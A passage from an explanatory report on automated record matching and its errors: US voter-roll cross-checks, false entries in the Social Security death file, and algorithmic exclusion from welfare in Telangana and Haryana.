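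The ratio leaves out false matches. If officials had ignored the digits and cancelled the earlier registration in all 34,900 pairs, they could have impeded about 5,700 legitimate votes, or about 800 for each double vote prevented. They often couldn't have checked the digits, because at least one state lacked them for 65% of the pairs on Iowa's list.

These figures come from one state and from pairs with complete data, where double voting may be unusually rare. Even if double voting were ten times as common, the strategy would impede about 36 legitimate votes for each double vote prevented.

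### Indiana's points

Under the National Voter Registration Act of 1993, a state that believes a voter has moved may cancel the registration on those grounds only if the voter either confirms the move in writing or fails to answer a notice and then doesn't vote through two federal general elections.

Until 2017, an Indiana county official who received a Crosscheck match had to establish that both records belonged to one person, that the other state's registration was later, and that the voter had authorised the cancellation. Without that authorisation, the county sent the voter a notice. In 2017 the legislature passed Act 442, which removed the authorisation and notice requirements. Once an official had decided that the records matched and the other registration was later, the county had to cancel the Indiana registration.

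State officials gave each pair of records points for the fields that agreed and sent the counties only the pairs above a threshold. The points appear in the law that later replaced Act 442, as published by FindLaw in January 2024. A pair needs 75 points. The law requires an identical name and birth date, which together give 55. A matching full Social Security number adds 40, its last four digits 10, an Indiana driver's licence number 50, a street address 10, and a middle name, a suffix such as "Jr" or a postcode 5 each.

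Unlike the Fellegi–Sunter weights, these points are the same for common and rare names, and a disagreement subtracts nothing. Still, 75 is hard to reach for someone who has moved, because a new address and postcode earn no points. Matching the last four digits and the middle name brings the total only to 70. Most pairs that reached 75 probably belonged to one person, but as the Iowa figures show, that doesn't establish which registration the person uses.

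County officials could not easily check the matches. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana in *Common Cause Indiana v. Lawson* (2018), their screens showed the voter's personal details but no source documents or registration dates. Some officials assumed that the Indiana registration was the older one. Some counties approved every match. Other officials cancelled the registrations of people with unusual names and kept those of people with common names, which makes statistical sense. Because practices varied, a voter's treatment depended on the county.

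Indiana argued that registering in another state amounts to asking for removal, and that anyone removed by mistake could still vote through a fallback procedure. The court answered that the information came from Crosscheck, not from the voter. Federal law requires a notice and a waiting period even when voters have told the postal service they are moving. The court blocked Act 442 in June 2018. According to the state, nobody had yet lost a registration under it.

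The Seventh Circuit upheld the order in *Common Cause Indiana v. Lawson* (2019), finding that Indiana had equated double registration with double voting. The court objected to how the state used the Crosscheck results, not to its participation in the program.

Indiana then replaced Act 442 with Act 334, left Crosscheck, and set up its own list-comparison system, the Indiana Data Enhancement Association. The new law restored the requirement that the voter authorise the cancellation. But it also required counties to treat any match forwarded by the state as confirmation that the voter had asked to be removed, with no signature needed. Only nine other states had registration forms on which a voter could authorise a cancellation. Because voters received no notice, they could not rebut the match, which made the rule harsher than a rebuttable presumption.

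In 2021 the Seventh Circuit struck down that provision and left the rest of the procedure in place. Indiana may still cancel a registration immediately if it holds a form on which the voter expressly authorised the cancellation. By January 2024 the state's code required a copy of the signed application.

### Wisconsin's movers

Indiana's case was about a notice the state didn't send. Wisconsin did send notices, but most of the people it had wrongly flagged didn't answer.

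In 2017 the Electronic Registration Information Center (ERIC), a non-profit organisation that compares records for its member states, identified 341,855 Wisconsin voters who might have moved. It used driver's licence records, vehicle records and postal changes of address as well as voter lists, but still flagged some people who had only registered a car at a holiday home or a child's college address. Wisconsin sent each flagged voter a postcard, and 6,153 replied that they had not moved. The state removed the other 335,702, which it could do at once because the 1993 Act doesn't apply there.

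Some of those people turned up to vote in February 2018. The state restored 12,133 registrations and printed separate poll books listing the remaining suspected movers. Anyone listed who still lived at their old address could sign the book and vote.

In *The racial burden of voter list maintenance errors* (2021), Huber, Meredith and colleagues used a sample of those public poll books to measure the mistakes. They estimated that about 9,000 people on the lists voted in 2018 from the address that ERIC had flagged as out of date. Allowing for people who had received a new registration number, this was about 4% of the people on the lists. Among suspected movers who voted, the share was about 9%. The true error rate was above 4%, because the researchers couldn't identify people who hadn't moved and didn't vote.

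About 27,000 people, or 8% of everyone flagged, replied to the postcard, had their registrations restored by the state or voted from the flagged address. Fewer than a quarter of them had replied. Some people take such cards for junk mail or a scam, and others never get them. An unanswered card is therefore weak evidence that someone has moved, which is a good reason for the federal waiting period. Huber and colleagues suggest that a card the post office returns as undeliverable is better evidence, and 83,743 of the Wisconsin cards came back that way.

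The errors also affected minority registrants more often than white registrants. About 2.7% of white registrants in the poll books voted from the flagged address, compared with 6.5% of minority registrants. The researchers used each person's predicted race. Differences in turnout don't explain the gap, because among suspected movers who voted, about 10% of white people, 17% of Hispanic people and 21% of Black people did so from the flagged address. Comparing people within the same municipality reduced the gap by about a third.

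The researchers had expected apartment buildings to explain it, since a missing unit number can make one address look like two. But people in apartments were slightly less likely to have been wrongly flagged. The researchers now suspect that officials have more trouble identifying the latest address of people who move often, but they had no data on past moves to test this.

Voters whom Wisconsin had flagged by mistake still had to correct the error, but they only had to sign at the polling place. Outsiders could count these errors only through the poll books, because ERIC's agreement with its members bars the members from disclosing its data, and Wisconsin had refused the researchers' request for the full list.

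### The case for matching, and what came after Crosscheck

*Cross-State Strategic Voting* (Dahl, Engelberg and colleagues, 2023) estimated that 6.1 million people, 3.1% of voters, were registered in two states in October 2020. It too compared the number of shared birthdays with the number expected by chance. When exactly two registrations in the country had a given name and both had the same birth year, they also shared a birthday 87.5% of the time, compared with 0.3% expected by chance. Two registrations that match on a rare name and full birth date therefore nearly always belong to one person.

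The paper found that double voting was extremely rare, at most 0.034% of registrations. But people registered in two states can choose where to vote, and they favoured swing states and states that mail ballots to everyone. The paper estimates that 317,000 votes were cast this way in 2020. These votes didn't change the result in any state, because they came from supporters of both parties, but they could matter in an election as close as Florida's in 2000, which was decided by 537 votes.

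List matching has also resulted in criminal charges. Kobach reported that Crosscheck had led Kansas to refer 14 suspected double votes from 2008 and 2010 for prosecution, and that Colorado had indicted four people in its first year in the program. The Heritage Foundation's *The Double Voting Problem* argues that too few states compare their lists and that some do nothing with the reports they receive. Huber and colleagues think states should keep using ERIC because a large majority of the people it flagged had moved.

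MIT Election Lab describes a gentler method that Oregon and Washington tried in 2008. After comparing 5.5 million records, they wrote to 1,312 matched voters in counties along their border to ask whether they wanted to cancel the registration they no longer needed. The states removed 731 registrations based on the replies and kept those of voters who didn't answer. In 2006, Kentucky removed 8,105 voters after comparing its rolls with those of South Carolina and Tennessee using full Social Security numbers. A month later, 259 of them came to vote in a primary, and a court ordered the state to restore everyone it had removed.

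Crosscheck ended because of security problems. Public records requests in 2017 showed that the program kept its files on an insecure server and sent passwords by email, and the personal details of 945 voters became public. Kansas suspended it in 2019 after a lawsuit.

States now use several separate systems. ERIC had 24 member states and the District of Columbia in May 2025. Nine states, including Florida, Ohio and Texas, had left since 2022. Members send ERIC their voter and driver's licence records at least every 60 days, and by April 2025 ERIC had identified 13.5 million moves between states. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Modernizing Voter List Maintenance* (2025) recommends that federal law give states an incentive to join an interstate program.

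Alabama started its own database in 2023, and nine other states have signed agreements to share their voter lists with it. Five of the nine states that left ERIC, including Alabama, now take part. MIT Election Lab found little public information about how the database matches records or what results it has produced.

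## "Deceased": the US Social Security death file

The Social Security Administration (SSA) keeps something close to a national register of deaths in the United States because it needs to know when to stop paying people. Its master record, the Numident, covers everyone who has applied for a Social Security number. It holds their name, date and place of birth, parents' names and, if the agency has learned of it, date of death. The agency extracts a list of the dead, the Death Master File, from the Numident and shares it with other organisations.

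### How a death enters the record

States report most deaths, and funeral homes, relatives, banks and federal agencies report others, according to CBS News' *What Social Security says to do if you're incorrectly listed as dead*. The amount of checking depends on who made the report and whether the person was drawing benefits. The Social Security Administration's *Reports of Death* (2024), part of the manual its staff work from, sets these rules:

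| Who reports the death | Whose death | What staff check |
|---|---|---|
| A relative, doctor, lawyer or person who manages the benefits | Someone drawing benefits | Nothing further |
| The Medicare agency, the Department of Veterans Affairs, a welfare office, a friend or a neighbour | Someone drawing benefits | Whether the person has died |
| Anyone who identifies themselves | Someone not drawing benefits | The dead person's details, but not the death |

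Staff often call reports of the first kind "verified", although they are instructed not to verify them. The word describes how close the reporter was to the dead person. Relatives usually know when someone has died, and demanding documents from a widow before stopping her husband's pension would let overpayments build up, which the government then reclaims from the bank. But relatives and benefit managers sometimes make incorrect reports.

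For reports of the second kind, staff try to reach the person, a relative or an agent. If that fails, they send a letter and wait 45 days. If nobody has confirmed or denied the death by then, they "consider the person deceased" and enter the reported date, according to the Social Security Administration's *Identifying and Resolving Death Alerts* (2026).

An unanswered letter doesn't prove that someone has died, because many living people don't reply either. More than three quarters of the Wisconsin voters found to have been wrongly flagged as movers had not returned their postcards. If living pensioners replied at the same rate, an unanswered letter would multiply the odds of death by only about 1.3. They probably reply more often, because their income is at stake, but a patient in hospital may never see the letter.

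Staff can stop a person's benefits without documentary proof of death, but they need it to start paying that person's widow or child. A death certificate, a funeral director's statement or a state's electronic registration is enough. If the Numident entry rests on weaker evidence, the Social Security Administration's *Use of Numident Death Data* (2026) requires staff to tell the claimant that its source "is not 100% reliable and therefore cannot be used as evidence of death". The same entry can therefore end a man's pension without being enough to start his widow's, and both rules save the agency money.

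### How the entry spreads

An employee enters the death in a program that updates the Numident overnight. In most cases, the program also updates the payment records, according to the Social Security Administration's *Processing Reports of Death Using the Death Information Processing System (DIPS)* (2023). The entry then passes automatically to the Death Master File and appears there the next morning. Jeremiah Schofield, a former senior executive at the agency, described this timing in a disclosure that Democratic senators Blumenthal and Warren (2026) attached to a letter.

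Federal agencies that pay benefits receive the full file. The Commerce Department sells a public extract, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Social Security Administration's Death Data* (2020). Kiplinger lists credit bureaus, banks, insurers, state tax authorities and medical systems among the organisations that compare their records with the weekly and monthly updates.

Medicare then ends the person's coverage, so the pharmacy can't fill their prescriptions. Banks lock accounts, stop automatic bill payments and reject incoming deposits. Credit bureaus flag the Social Security number as a dead person's, which cuts off credit cards.

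Each organisation has a sensible reason to trust the file, since nearly all its entries are right and a dead customer's account attracts fraud. But a bank may have better evidence of whether a customer is alive. If she came to the counter with her passport the day after her recorded death, a rule based on the file alone would still lock her account.

### Proving that you are alive

Adrienne Wells-Chapman, the Atlanta heart patient, contacted the agency repeatedly, but according to Kiplinger, it doesn't correct mistaken death records by phone or online. The person has to visit a local office with proof of identity. A passport or driver's licence is accepted, and a church membership record may be, but a Medicare card is not.

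An employee at the office must interview the person face to face, with some exceptions, and record what went wrong. The employee then deletes the death from the Numident. If the death came from a state's electronic registration, a manager must approve the deletion the same day, or the employee has to start again. The manual sets no such condition for adding a death. The extra approval is presumably meant to prevent employees from restoring a dead person's record to collect the payments, but it also delays corrections for living pensioners.

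Deleting the death entry restores the record for retirement and disability insurance, but the employee has to separately correct the record for Supplemental Security Income, the payment for older and disabled people with little money.

The person then gets a letter to show to banks, doctors and credit bureaus. CBS News reported that an 82-year-old man whose Social Security and Medicare had stopped needed nearly three weeks to reverse the error. The agency was still looking into Wells-Chapman's case in June 2026, nine months after listing her as dead. Martin O'Malley, a former commissioner of the agency, told WSB-TV in 2025 that staff cuts had contributed to delays and clerical errors.

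### Why the copies stay wrong

The correction removes the person from both the Numident and the Death Master File, but it doesn't reopen a closed bank account. The templates in the Social Security Administration's *Language Exhibits for Erroneous Death Cases* (2023) show that the agency will write to the bank only if the person names the bank and signs a consent slip. The slip allows the agency to disclose that the holder of a particular Social Security number is alive.

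This protects privacy, but the person has to know who holds a wrong copy, and often she will find out only when someone refuses her a service. The agency sends out the correction only on request, although it did not ask her before sending out the false death record.

Another template is for people whom the agency correctly lists as alive but another organisation lists as dead. Medicare has its own procedure, and Home Health Line's *CMS details steps to fix incorrect death dates* (2026) describes new instructions, due to take effect in July 2026, that include how to adjust a claim that gives a date of death for a living patient. The Privacy Act's duty to verify a computer match binds government agencies, so it doesn't help people dealing with a bank.

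The Medicare agency and the Department of Veterans Affairs both report deaths to Social Security, so a false death date that remains in their files after Social Security corrects its own could come back as a new report. Staff would have to check the report if the person draws benefits, but otherwise they could post it without checking the death again. A note about the earlier mistake would warn them.

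### What the auditors found

Staff often leave no such note. *Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased* (24 June 2026), a report by the SSA's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, examined how staff had corrected wrong death entries. The auditors identified 24,219 people drawing benefits who had at least one wrong entry between January 2020 and December 2024, and drew a random sample of 175 of them.

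| Outcome in the sample | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Staff followed the rules | 95 | 54% |
| Staff did not document why they recorded or removed the death | 78 | 45% |
| Staff did not update payment records to restore benefits | 2 | 1% |

In 61 of the 78 undocumented cases, staff had not created the required evidence screen. If the sample is representative, staff left no adequate explanation for about 10,800 of the 24,219 people, give or take 1,800. Roughly 280 people may also not have received benefits they were due after their records were corrected, but this figure is based on only two cases, too few for a firm estimate.

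Without a recorded reason, an employee can't answer Wells-Chapman's question about how the entry got there, and the agency can't tell which kind of mistake to prevent. If an employee mistypes one digit of the Social Security number from a genuine death report, a living person is recorded as dead and the dead person stays recorded as alive. A second check of the number would prevent both the false match and the missed match. That check wouldn't help when a relative reports a death that never happened.

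The auditors attributed the gaps to the agency's manual, which has one page on what to do when a person recorded as dead is alive and another on how to correct the entry. Only the second page requires staff to document the reason, and the first doesn't refer them to it. The auditors suggested clearer guidance but made no formal recommendations, and the agency did not comment on their draft.

The audit also reports that the agency posted 5.6 million deaths to the Numident in 2025 and later determined that 12,504 of them, or 0.22%, were wrong. This probably understates the error rate for ordinary reports. The agency usually receives about 3 million reports a year, and much of the excess in 2025 probably came from a clean-up of very old records, where a mistake about a living person is unlikely. If nearly all the errors came from 3 million ordinary reports, the rate for those reports was about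 0.4%. The count also includes only errors that somebody has noticed.

### Dead people without a death date

The file also omits many people who have died. In 2016 the inspector general found that the Death Master File left out about 8.7 million people whose Numident records contained a date of death (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2024). Agencies that rely on the file could keep paying them. A later audit estimated that 595,000 records still needed updating (SSA Office of the Inspector General, *SSA Inconsistent in Addressing Death Data Across Agency Records*, 2022).

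Stricter checks on incoming reports reduce the number of living people wrongly listed as dead but increase the number of real deaths left out. States sent the agency about 13.7 million death reports between November 2018 and October 2022, and its program rejected about a tenth of them. About 702,000 of the rejected reports were valid and about 773,000 were wrong or duplicates, according to an inspector general's release in Social Security News' *The Actual Scope Of The Problem* (2025). Accepting every report would have added the 702,000 real deaths. The duplicates would have done little harm, but if even a tenth of the 773,000 had put a living person on the file, there would have been about 19,000 more false deaths a year.

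The SSA Office of the Inspector General has since pressed for more matches. Its *Report Finds SSA Could Improve the Administration of its Programs* (2026) says outdated matching rules leave millions of outside records unverified, which limits the agency's ability to prevent improper payments.

The agency used to leave the date of death blank in the Numident for millions of people born more than a century ago. Managers told the inspector general that these people weren't drawing benefits and that filling in the dates carried "a significant risk of recording incorrect death information". In early 2025 Elon Musk, who led the cost-cutting Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), wrongly presented such blanks as evidence that extremely old people were collecting benefits. Leland Dudek, then the agency's acting commissioner, replied that the people with blank dates were not necessarily receiving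 benefits.

The agency filled in the blank death dates anyway. Anderson's *SSA Pushes Back on Claims of Widespread Death Record Fraud* quotes DOGE's announcement that the agency had marked about 3.2 million people listed as 120 or older as dead by 18 March 2025. Schofield, who had objected, says he gave in to pressure from DOGE because he feared for his job. He also says the dates were false but the people were very probably dead. Staff screened the records first and refused to change younger people's records without documents. The working group had planned a test run, followed by two to four weeks to see whether anyone complained that their benefits had stopped, but according to the disclosure, Dudek ordered them not to wait.

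In October 2026 the Social Security Administration announced that it had used its own systems and State Department data to add 17 million death dates since the start of President Trump's second term (Money Talks News, *Social Security Database Gets Major Cleanup. Does It Impact You?*, 2026). This description doesn't show how many of the dates are based on a report of death and how many on age alone.

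The reasoning that set the threshold for stopping Maria Keller's pension also applies here. For someone who draws no benefits, a missing death date does little harm, while a false one can shut a living person out of a bank account and a job. If the false date does 1,000 times as much harm, the agency should be at least 99.9% sure before entering it. Even if it had been exactly that sure of each of the 17 million, about 17,000 living people would now have a false death date, more than the 12,504 errors found in 2025. The real risk is far lower for people listed as 120 or older, but not for those listed as 100, because about 53,000 people aged 100 or older draw Social Security.

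The argument for filling in missing death dates is that fraudsters can use dead people's numbers, and other agencies rely on the file when they pay benefits. A missing date is therefore more harmful than the agency's own accounts suggest, though probably not harmful enough to justify guessing about anyone who might be alive.

### Entering deaths for their effect

In April 2025 the agency recorded thousands of people as dead with no reason to think they had died. Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, had written to Dudek on 7 April asking the agency to use all lawful measures to stop convicted criminals and suspected terrorists without legal status from using Social Security numbers. Her department supplied a list of more than 6,000 names.

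Schofield's office refused to enter the deaths. The agency's lawyers had advised that recording a death without evidence was illegal. According to the disclosure, someone in the chief information officer's department then gave everyone on the list the same date of death, 8 March 2025. Schofield found out when field offices called to ask what to do about the living people who were turning up.

In a letter of 18 August 2025 to Senator Ron Wyden, the SSA Office of the Inspector General (2025) reported that the agency had confirmed adding 6,231 people to its death records at Dudek's direction and reversing the entries in early June. The reason given differed from Noem's. Homeland Security had told the agency that these people's parole, a temporary permission to be in the country, had ended. The list included a 13-year-old, according to Washington Post reporting cited in the disclosure, and staff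 who checked some of the youngest people found no sign of crimes. White House officials had said that those listed were on the terror watchlist or had FBI criminal records.

Social Security can't order a bank to close an account or an employer to dismiss someone, but entering a date of death has much the same effect, and no bank or employer has to judge the person's immigration status. Dudek, who had also heard doubts about the legality, told the Washington Post about renaming the file, replacing "death" with "ineligible". "Death is a state of ineligibility," Dudek said, in the version of the story that the Daily Herald published as *Trump officials planned to mark 2.7 million living people as dead*. The new name doesn't change the bank's rule, which is for customers who have died.

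Schofield says Homeland Security sent a second list, with 2.7 million names, in late April. Schofield and a colleague had 25 randomly chosen records checked. All 25 people were alive, and only two seemed to need further investigation of their immigration status. A sample of 25 can't rule out some deaths on the list, but it shows that the list was not made up of dead people.

Schofield also describes overhearing a call in May with Jon Koval, who had worked with DOGE at Social Security and then moved to Homeland Security. By Schofield's account, Koval expected that the hardship would drive people falsely listed as dead to leave the country, or that they would go to a Social Security office to prove they were alive and immigration officers would detain them. In the second case, officers would be using the procedure for correcting an error to find the people it was meant to help.

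The only evidence for the call is a former official's sworn statement. Schofield asked others to confirm the account publicly, and none would. Koval did not respond to the Washington Post, and the agency says it never added the 2.7 million names.

At a hearing on 10 June 2026, a congressman asked Frank Bisignano, who succeeded Dudek, whether the agency had knowingly added living people to the file. Bisignano replied that it was not doing so and had added no living people since he took office, according to FedScoop's *SSA hasn’t marked living people as dead in database, commissioner says* (2026). His answer doesn't cover the April 2025 entries, which Dudek ordered. He presumably meant deliberate entries, because the agency records thousands of living people as dead by mistake every year. In a letter to Wyden, Bisignano (2025) had already confirmed that the immigrants no longer appeared as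 deceased.

From 23 June 2025 the agency instead put a special indicator on the same people's records. It means that the agency may have properly issued the number but the holder has no current immigration status. Unlike the false death entries, the indicator describes immigration status, and Schofield had suggested such a code as a less harmful alternative. Warren, Wyden and Durbin (2025) objected that the agency was falsely applying fraud codes to push immigrants to leave. In a September letter, a group of senators argued that the indicator, like the false deaths, was meant to make the numbers unusable, and again asked the inspector general to investigate (U.S. Senate, 2025).

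The inspector general had told Wyden that the audit office did not plan to examine the matter further. The 2026 audit covers corrections for 2020 to 2024, so its sample ends a few months before the immigrants were entered as dead. It gives a total of 12,504 wrong death entries for 2025 but does not break them down by cause. If that total includes the 6,231 immigrants, the agency made about half of that year's known errors on purpose.

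## "Ineligible" and "dead": merged welfare records in two Indian states

A false death record in the US file spreads from one agency to many organisations. The Indian state of Telangana instead uses software to combine records from many agencies into one profile of each welfare claimant. A mistake in any of those records, or in how the software joins them, can cause a family to lose its food aid.

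About two-thirds of India's 1.4 billion people can buy subsidised grain with a ration card. In Telangana the card goes to the oldest woman in a family. The family must earn less than 150,000 rupees a year in the countryside or 200,000 in a town (about $1,800 and $2,400) and own no four-wheeled vehicle. No member may hold a regular job or own a business such as a shop or rice mill. Until 2016 officials checked these conditions by visiting homes and reading documents, according to Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an investigation by Al Jazeera. That year they also began to consult Samagra Vedika, a system that the company Posidex Technologies had built for the Hyderabad police. By 2018 the state used it for most of its welfare schemes.

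### How a stranger's car enters a profile

Samagra Vedika searches about 30 government databases, including vehicle registrations, property tax, electricity connections and pensions. India's biometric identity number, Aadhaar, could link them, but the Supreme Court restricted its use in 2018. Three weeks later, Telangana offered its system to the national government as a way to profile citizens without Aadhaar, according to HuffPost India's *Telangana Offered Its Own 360 Degree Citizen Tracking System To Modi Govt* (2020). The software starts from a name and an address. According to Amnesty International (2024), a state presentation to the World Bank suggests that it also compares dates of birth, phone numbers and fathers' names.

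Amnesty explains that software of this kind follows the usual steps of record linkage, except that machine learning produces the match scores. When an official looks up an applicant, Samagra Vedika searches the databases for anything that breaks the eligibility rules, such as owning a car. If it finds a record that matches the applicant closely enough, it labels the applicant ineligible.

Because the rules apply to families, one false match disqualifies everyone on the card. If the software wrongly listed one person in a hundred as a car owner, it would mislabel about 3% of three-person families and nearly 10% of ten-person families.

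Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow who peels garlic for a living, lost her card in 2016. Officials held her renewal application for four years and refused it in 2021 because the family supposedly had a car. Samagra Vedika had wrongly matched her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, to a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali.

The two names differ by one word, and Syed and Ali are common names among Hyderabad's Muslims. Clerks may leave out a middle name, so software that required all three words to match would miss many true matches. A date of birth or a father's name could have distinguished the two men, but only some of the databases include these details.

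The officials who handled Bee's case had to check the label before deciding whether to follow it or override it with reasons and evidence. The rules still required them to verify the facts in person, but Bee says that nobody came. "If the officials came to my house, perhaps they would also see that," she told Al Jazeera, referring to the family's poverty. Overriding the label was harder than following it, because it meant showing that a family did not own a car, which is hard to document.

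With help from ASEEM, a non-profit organisation, Bee obtained the registration number of the car the system had linked to her family and traced its real owner. Officials agreed that the system had made a mistake, then refused her again because they said the family's income was too high, which Al Jazeera says was untrue. In January 2024 she still had no card. The false match explains the refusal in 2021, but it is unclear why the state cancelled her card five years earlier.

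### What the re-verification found

Between 2014 and 2019 Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards and refused 142,086 new applications, all without notice. The state initially claimed that all of these people were fraudulent claimants. Samagra Vedika can't have caused all of these cancellations and refusals, because the state only began using it for ration cards in 2016.

The activist S. Q. Masood, who works with ASEEM, challenged the cancellations in court. At a hearing in April 2022, the judges told the state "You cannot cancel before verification", according to *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification* (Chowdhury, 2022). Their order, in *S Q Masood versus State of Telangana & Ors* (2022), required the state to carry out field checks on all the cards it had cancelled under a 2016 central government directive. The state also had to consider complaints without undue delay and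 tell the court what field checks, if any, it had made before cancelling the cards.

The latest public results run to July 2022:

| Stage | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cards cancelled | about 1,900,000 | |
| Applications for re-verification | 491,899 | 26% of cancelled cards |
| Applications processed | 205,734 | 42% of applications |
| Applications approved | 15,471 | 7.5% of those processed |

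Al Jazeera concluded that the state had wrongly rejected at least 7.5% of the cards. "At least" is too strong, because the figure covers only families whose applications the state had processed. A family with a good income and a car had little reason to apply, so mistakes are probably more common among the applicants than among all 1.9 million cancelled cards. Some families that qualified in 2022 may also have been better off in 2016.

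However, some wrongly excluded people had probably died, moved away or never heard about the re-verification. A second refusal doesn't prove that a family was ineligible either. In Bee's case, officials admitted the false match and then found another reason to refuse her.

The proven errors amount to 0.8% of the cancelled cards. Parasa cites a newspaper report that verification in Medchal district found around 983 eligible cards among 95,040 deleted ones, or 1%. If 7.5% of all the applications deserved approval, the state wrongly cancelled about 37,000 cards, affecting over 110,000 people at three per card. If the same rate held for every cancelled card, the state wrongly cancelled about 143,000.

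### Amnesty's unfinished audit and the state's replies

Throughout 2023 Amnesty International tried to measure the software's errors directly. The state had refused to release the source code and data formats, saying that Posidex had "rights over" them, so Amnesty turned to EntityMatch, the general-purpose product on which Samagra Vedika is based. Amnesty planned to submit records of invented people, some of them duplicates, to see how often the software matched them wrongly and whether it did so more often for some groups. It gave up after a year because the product cost too much.

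So Amnesty's analysis is about the system's design and contains no measured error rate. It mainly argues that a state that has paid for such a system has to show that it finds enough fraud, so it has a reason to set the threshold low, which harms eligible families. Amnesty notes that the state's presentation to the World Bank begins with savings and mentions false accusations only much later. The argument is plausible but is an inference, since Telangana's threshold isn't public. Even a completed audit would not have revealed the threshold, because the state uses its own version of the software.

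Posidex did not reply to Amnesty's findings and refused Al Jazeera an interview. Jayesh Ranjan, the senior civil servant in the state's IT department, said that in-person checks had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption, and that several departments had tested Samagra Vedika on samples and found "very high levels of accuracy". Corruption was a problem in Indian welfare, but neither the state nor the company has published data that would let others check the accuracy claim.

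The state has also said that the system "never misses the right match" and produces the fewest false positives. When names are as ambiguous as Syed Ali's, no matching threshold can achieve both.

In South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024), Ranjan said that the system filtered out up to 95% of spurious applications, compared with 84% before. The state has separately put the rate of linking a house or vehicle to the wrong person at under 5%. The share of refusals that are wrong also depends on the share of applicants who are ineligible. If the system catches 95% of ineligible applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of eligible ones, about a third of its refusals are wrong when one applicant in ten is ineligible, but only 5% when half are.

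Al Jazeera's reporters visited three families and confirmed that the system had wrongly tagged all of them, though Ranjan told South First that Al Jazeera had highlighted "a single case" of a genuine applicant being excluded. In November 2023 the Telangana High Court found two petitioners eligible, according to The Reporters' Collective, but they had to wait until the state next issued cards.

### Haryana: a correct match to the wrong person

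The northern state of Haryana uses Aadhaar numbers to find people in registers of deaths, land, electricity use and income tax. Its database, the Parivar Pehchan Patra (family identity card), gives each family an eight-digit number. The state built the database in-house, launched it in 2019 and made it compulsory for welfare a year later.

A shared number should prevent mistakes like the one about Syed Ali, but it also reliably passes on wrong entries. The state explained how this happened in Haryana Vidhan Sabha's *Response to Calling Attention Motion No. 23* (2023), a reply to its legislature. People registering a death online have to enter the dead person's Aadhaar number, but some entered their own. The family database then automatically marked them as dead, and their pensions stopped.

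The numbers matched exactly, so no score or threshold was involved. The software could probably have caught many of these errors by comparing the name and age on the death registration with those of the number's holder. The mistake may also have left the person who had died recorded as alive, which can do harm too. In Haryana's Rohtak district, the pensions department stopped a 60-year-old woman's widow's pension because its records showed her husband as living, according to Dhawan, in *Errors in death-related records, several persons denied pension for months*.

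The state stopped the pensions of 277,115 elderly people and 52,479 widows over three years because it had recorded them as dead, according to Pulitzer Center's *In India, an Algorithm Declares Them Dead* (2024). Most of them probably had died. The state stopped about 92,000 old-age pensions a year among roughly 1.8 million recipients, or 5%, which is a believable death rate for people over 60. But Al Jazeera reports that several thousand were alive. Between July 2021 and August 2023 the state received 7,583 requests to mark someone as alive and settled 7,423 of them. That count leaves out people who didn't know about the procedure or gave up.

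The state also used the family database to stop pensions for other reasons, such as income, and it reversed far more of those decisions after a second check. By 18 February 2023 it had stopped 104,655 pensions of all kinds and restored 67,614, or 65%, after re-verification, according to Haryana Assembly's *Survey of Eligible Families* (2023). One district, Yamunanagar, raises the overall rate. It had 37,988 of the stopped pensions, 90% of which the state restored, and nearly all of them date from a single year, which suggests a bulk mistake. In the other districts, the state restored half of the pensions it had stopped.

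That half is probably too low. Outside Yamunanagar, the state had restored 61% of the pensions it stopped in 2021–22 but only 20% of those it stopped in 2022–23, presumably because it had not yet re-checked many of the recent ones. By August 2023 it had restored 44,050 (70%) of the 63,353 stopped old-age pensions. According to the death register, 17,661 of the remaining pensioners had died.

Another part of the system produced wrong incomes. When neither electronic records nor a field visit settled a family's income, the state derived it using what it calls "logic-based artificial intelligence". Daya Kor, a 64-year-old widow, lost her pension because the database showed annual incomes of 600,000 rupees each for her and her nine-year-old granddaughter. Her son says officials asked for an income certificate to correct the family record, but also asked for the family record to issue that certificate.

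### Proving that you are alive in Haryana

Under the official procedure, a family member asks online for the person to be marked as alive, and a district official then verifies the request in person. Many pensioners found the process much harder. Dhuli Chand, who was 102, lost his pension in early 2022. His family went to the district offices at least ten times, five of them with Chand, and filed a complaint on the chief minister's website. In September 2022 he rode a chariot to meet officials, dressed as a bridegroom, with a band and a placard stating that he was alive. The state then released his pension.

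Ram Chander and his wife Ompati learned in March 2022 that they were officially dead. They submitted a sworn statement in May, and in July the family database changed their status to alive. As with the US death file, the correction did not reach every copy, and another government database still listed them as dead. Their pensions restarted about six months after stopping, once the couple had appeared in person at the district office.

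Haryana is more careful when it starts a pension than when it stops one. Its software also identifies people who are entitled to a pension but have not applied, and officials ask for their consent before paying. By August 2023, 103,828 people had received pensions this way. Another 18,871, about 10% of those identified from the database, refused consent because their details were wrong. Asking first caught those errors before they had any effect. When the same database showed that somebody was dead or too rich to qualify, the state stopped the pension and left the person to object.

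### Savings claimed, and changes up to 2026

Posidex says on its website that its system can save a state "a few hundred crores every year" (several billion rupees). Without data on who lost their cards, no one can tell how much of that comes from preventing fraud. A couple like Bismillah Bee and her husband could buy 12 kilograms of rice a month at 1 rupee a kilogram instead of about 40, a subsidy of about 470 rupees. If the state wrongly cancels their card, it records the same saving as if they had been cheating.

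India's national auditor found that Haryana had paid 975 million rupees to dead pensioners between 2017 and 2020, according to ThePrint, so the state had a clear reason to look for them. But it later restored the pensions of 44,050 elderly people. If they each went without about 2,500 rupees a month for six months, as Ram Chander did, the state withheld some 660 million rupees from people entitled to it. Running the database cost just over a billion rupees up to July 2023.

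The database added people to the rolls as well as removing them. Another reply to the Haryana Assembly shows that the state cancelled the ration cards of 960,235 families in December 2022 after checking their declared details. But the number of cards for poor families rose from 2.70 million in January 2022 to 3.66 million in August 2023.

Telangana's new government was still using Samagra Vedika when it invited applications for ration cards in January 2024. It later sent teams door to door to check new applicants, including whether they had vehicles, according to *Telangana to verify new ration card applications door-to-door*. In July 2025 it began handing out more than 560,000 new cards, which South First reported as the end of an 11-year wait for thousands of families. A year later the state had 10.5 million cards covering 34 million people, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Ration Card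 e-KYC Mandatory by July 31; No Deadline Extension Yet* (2026). It is unclear whether Samagra Vedika still screens applicants.

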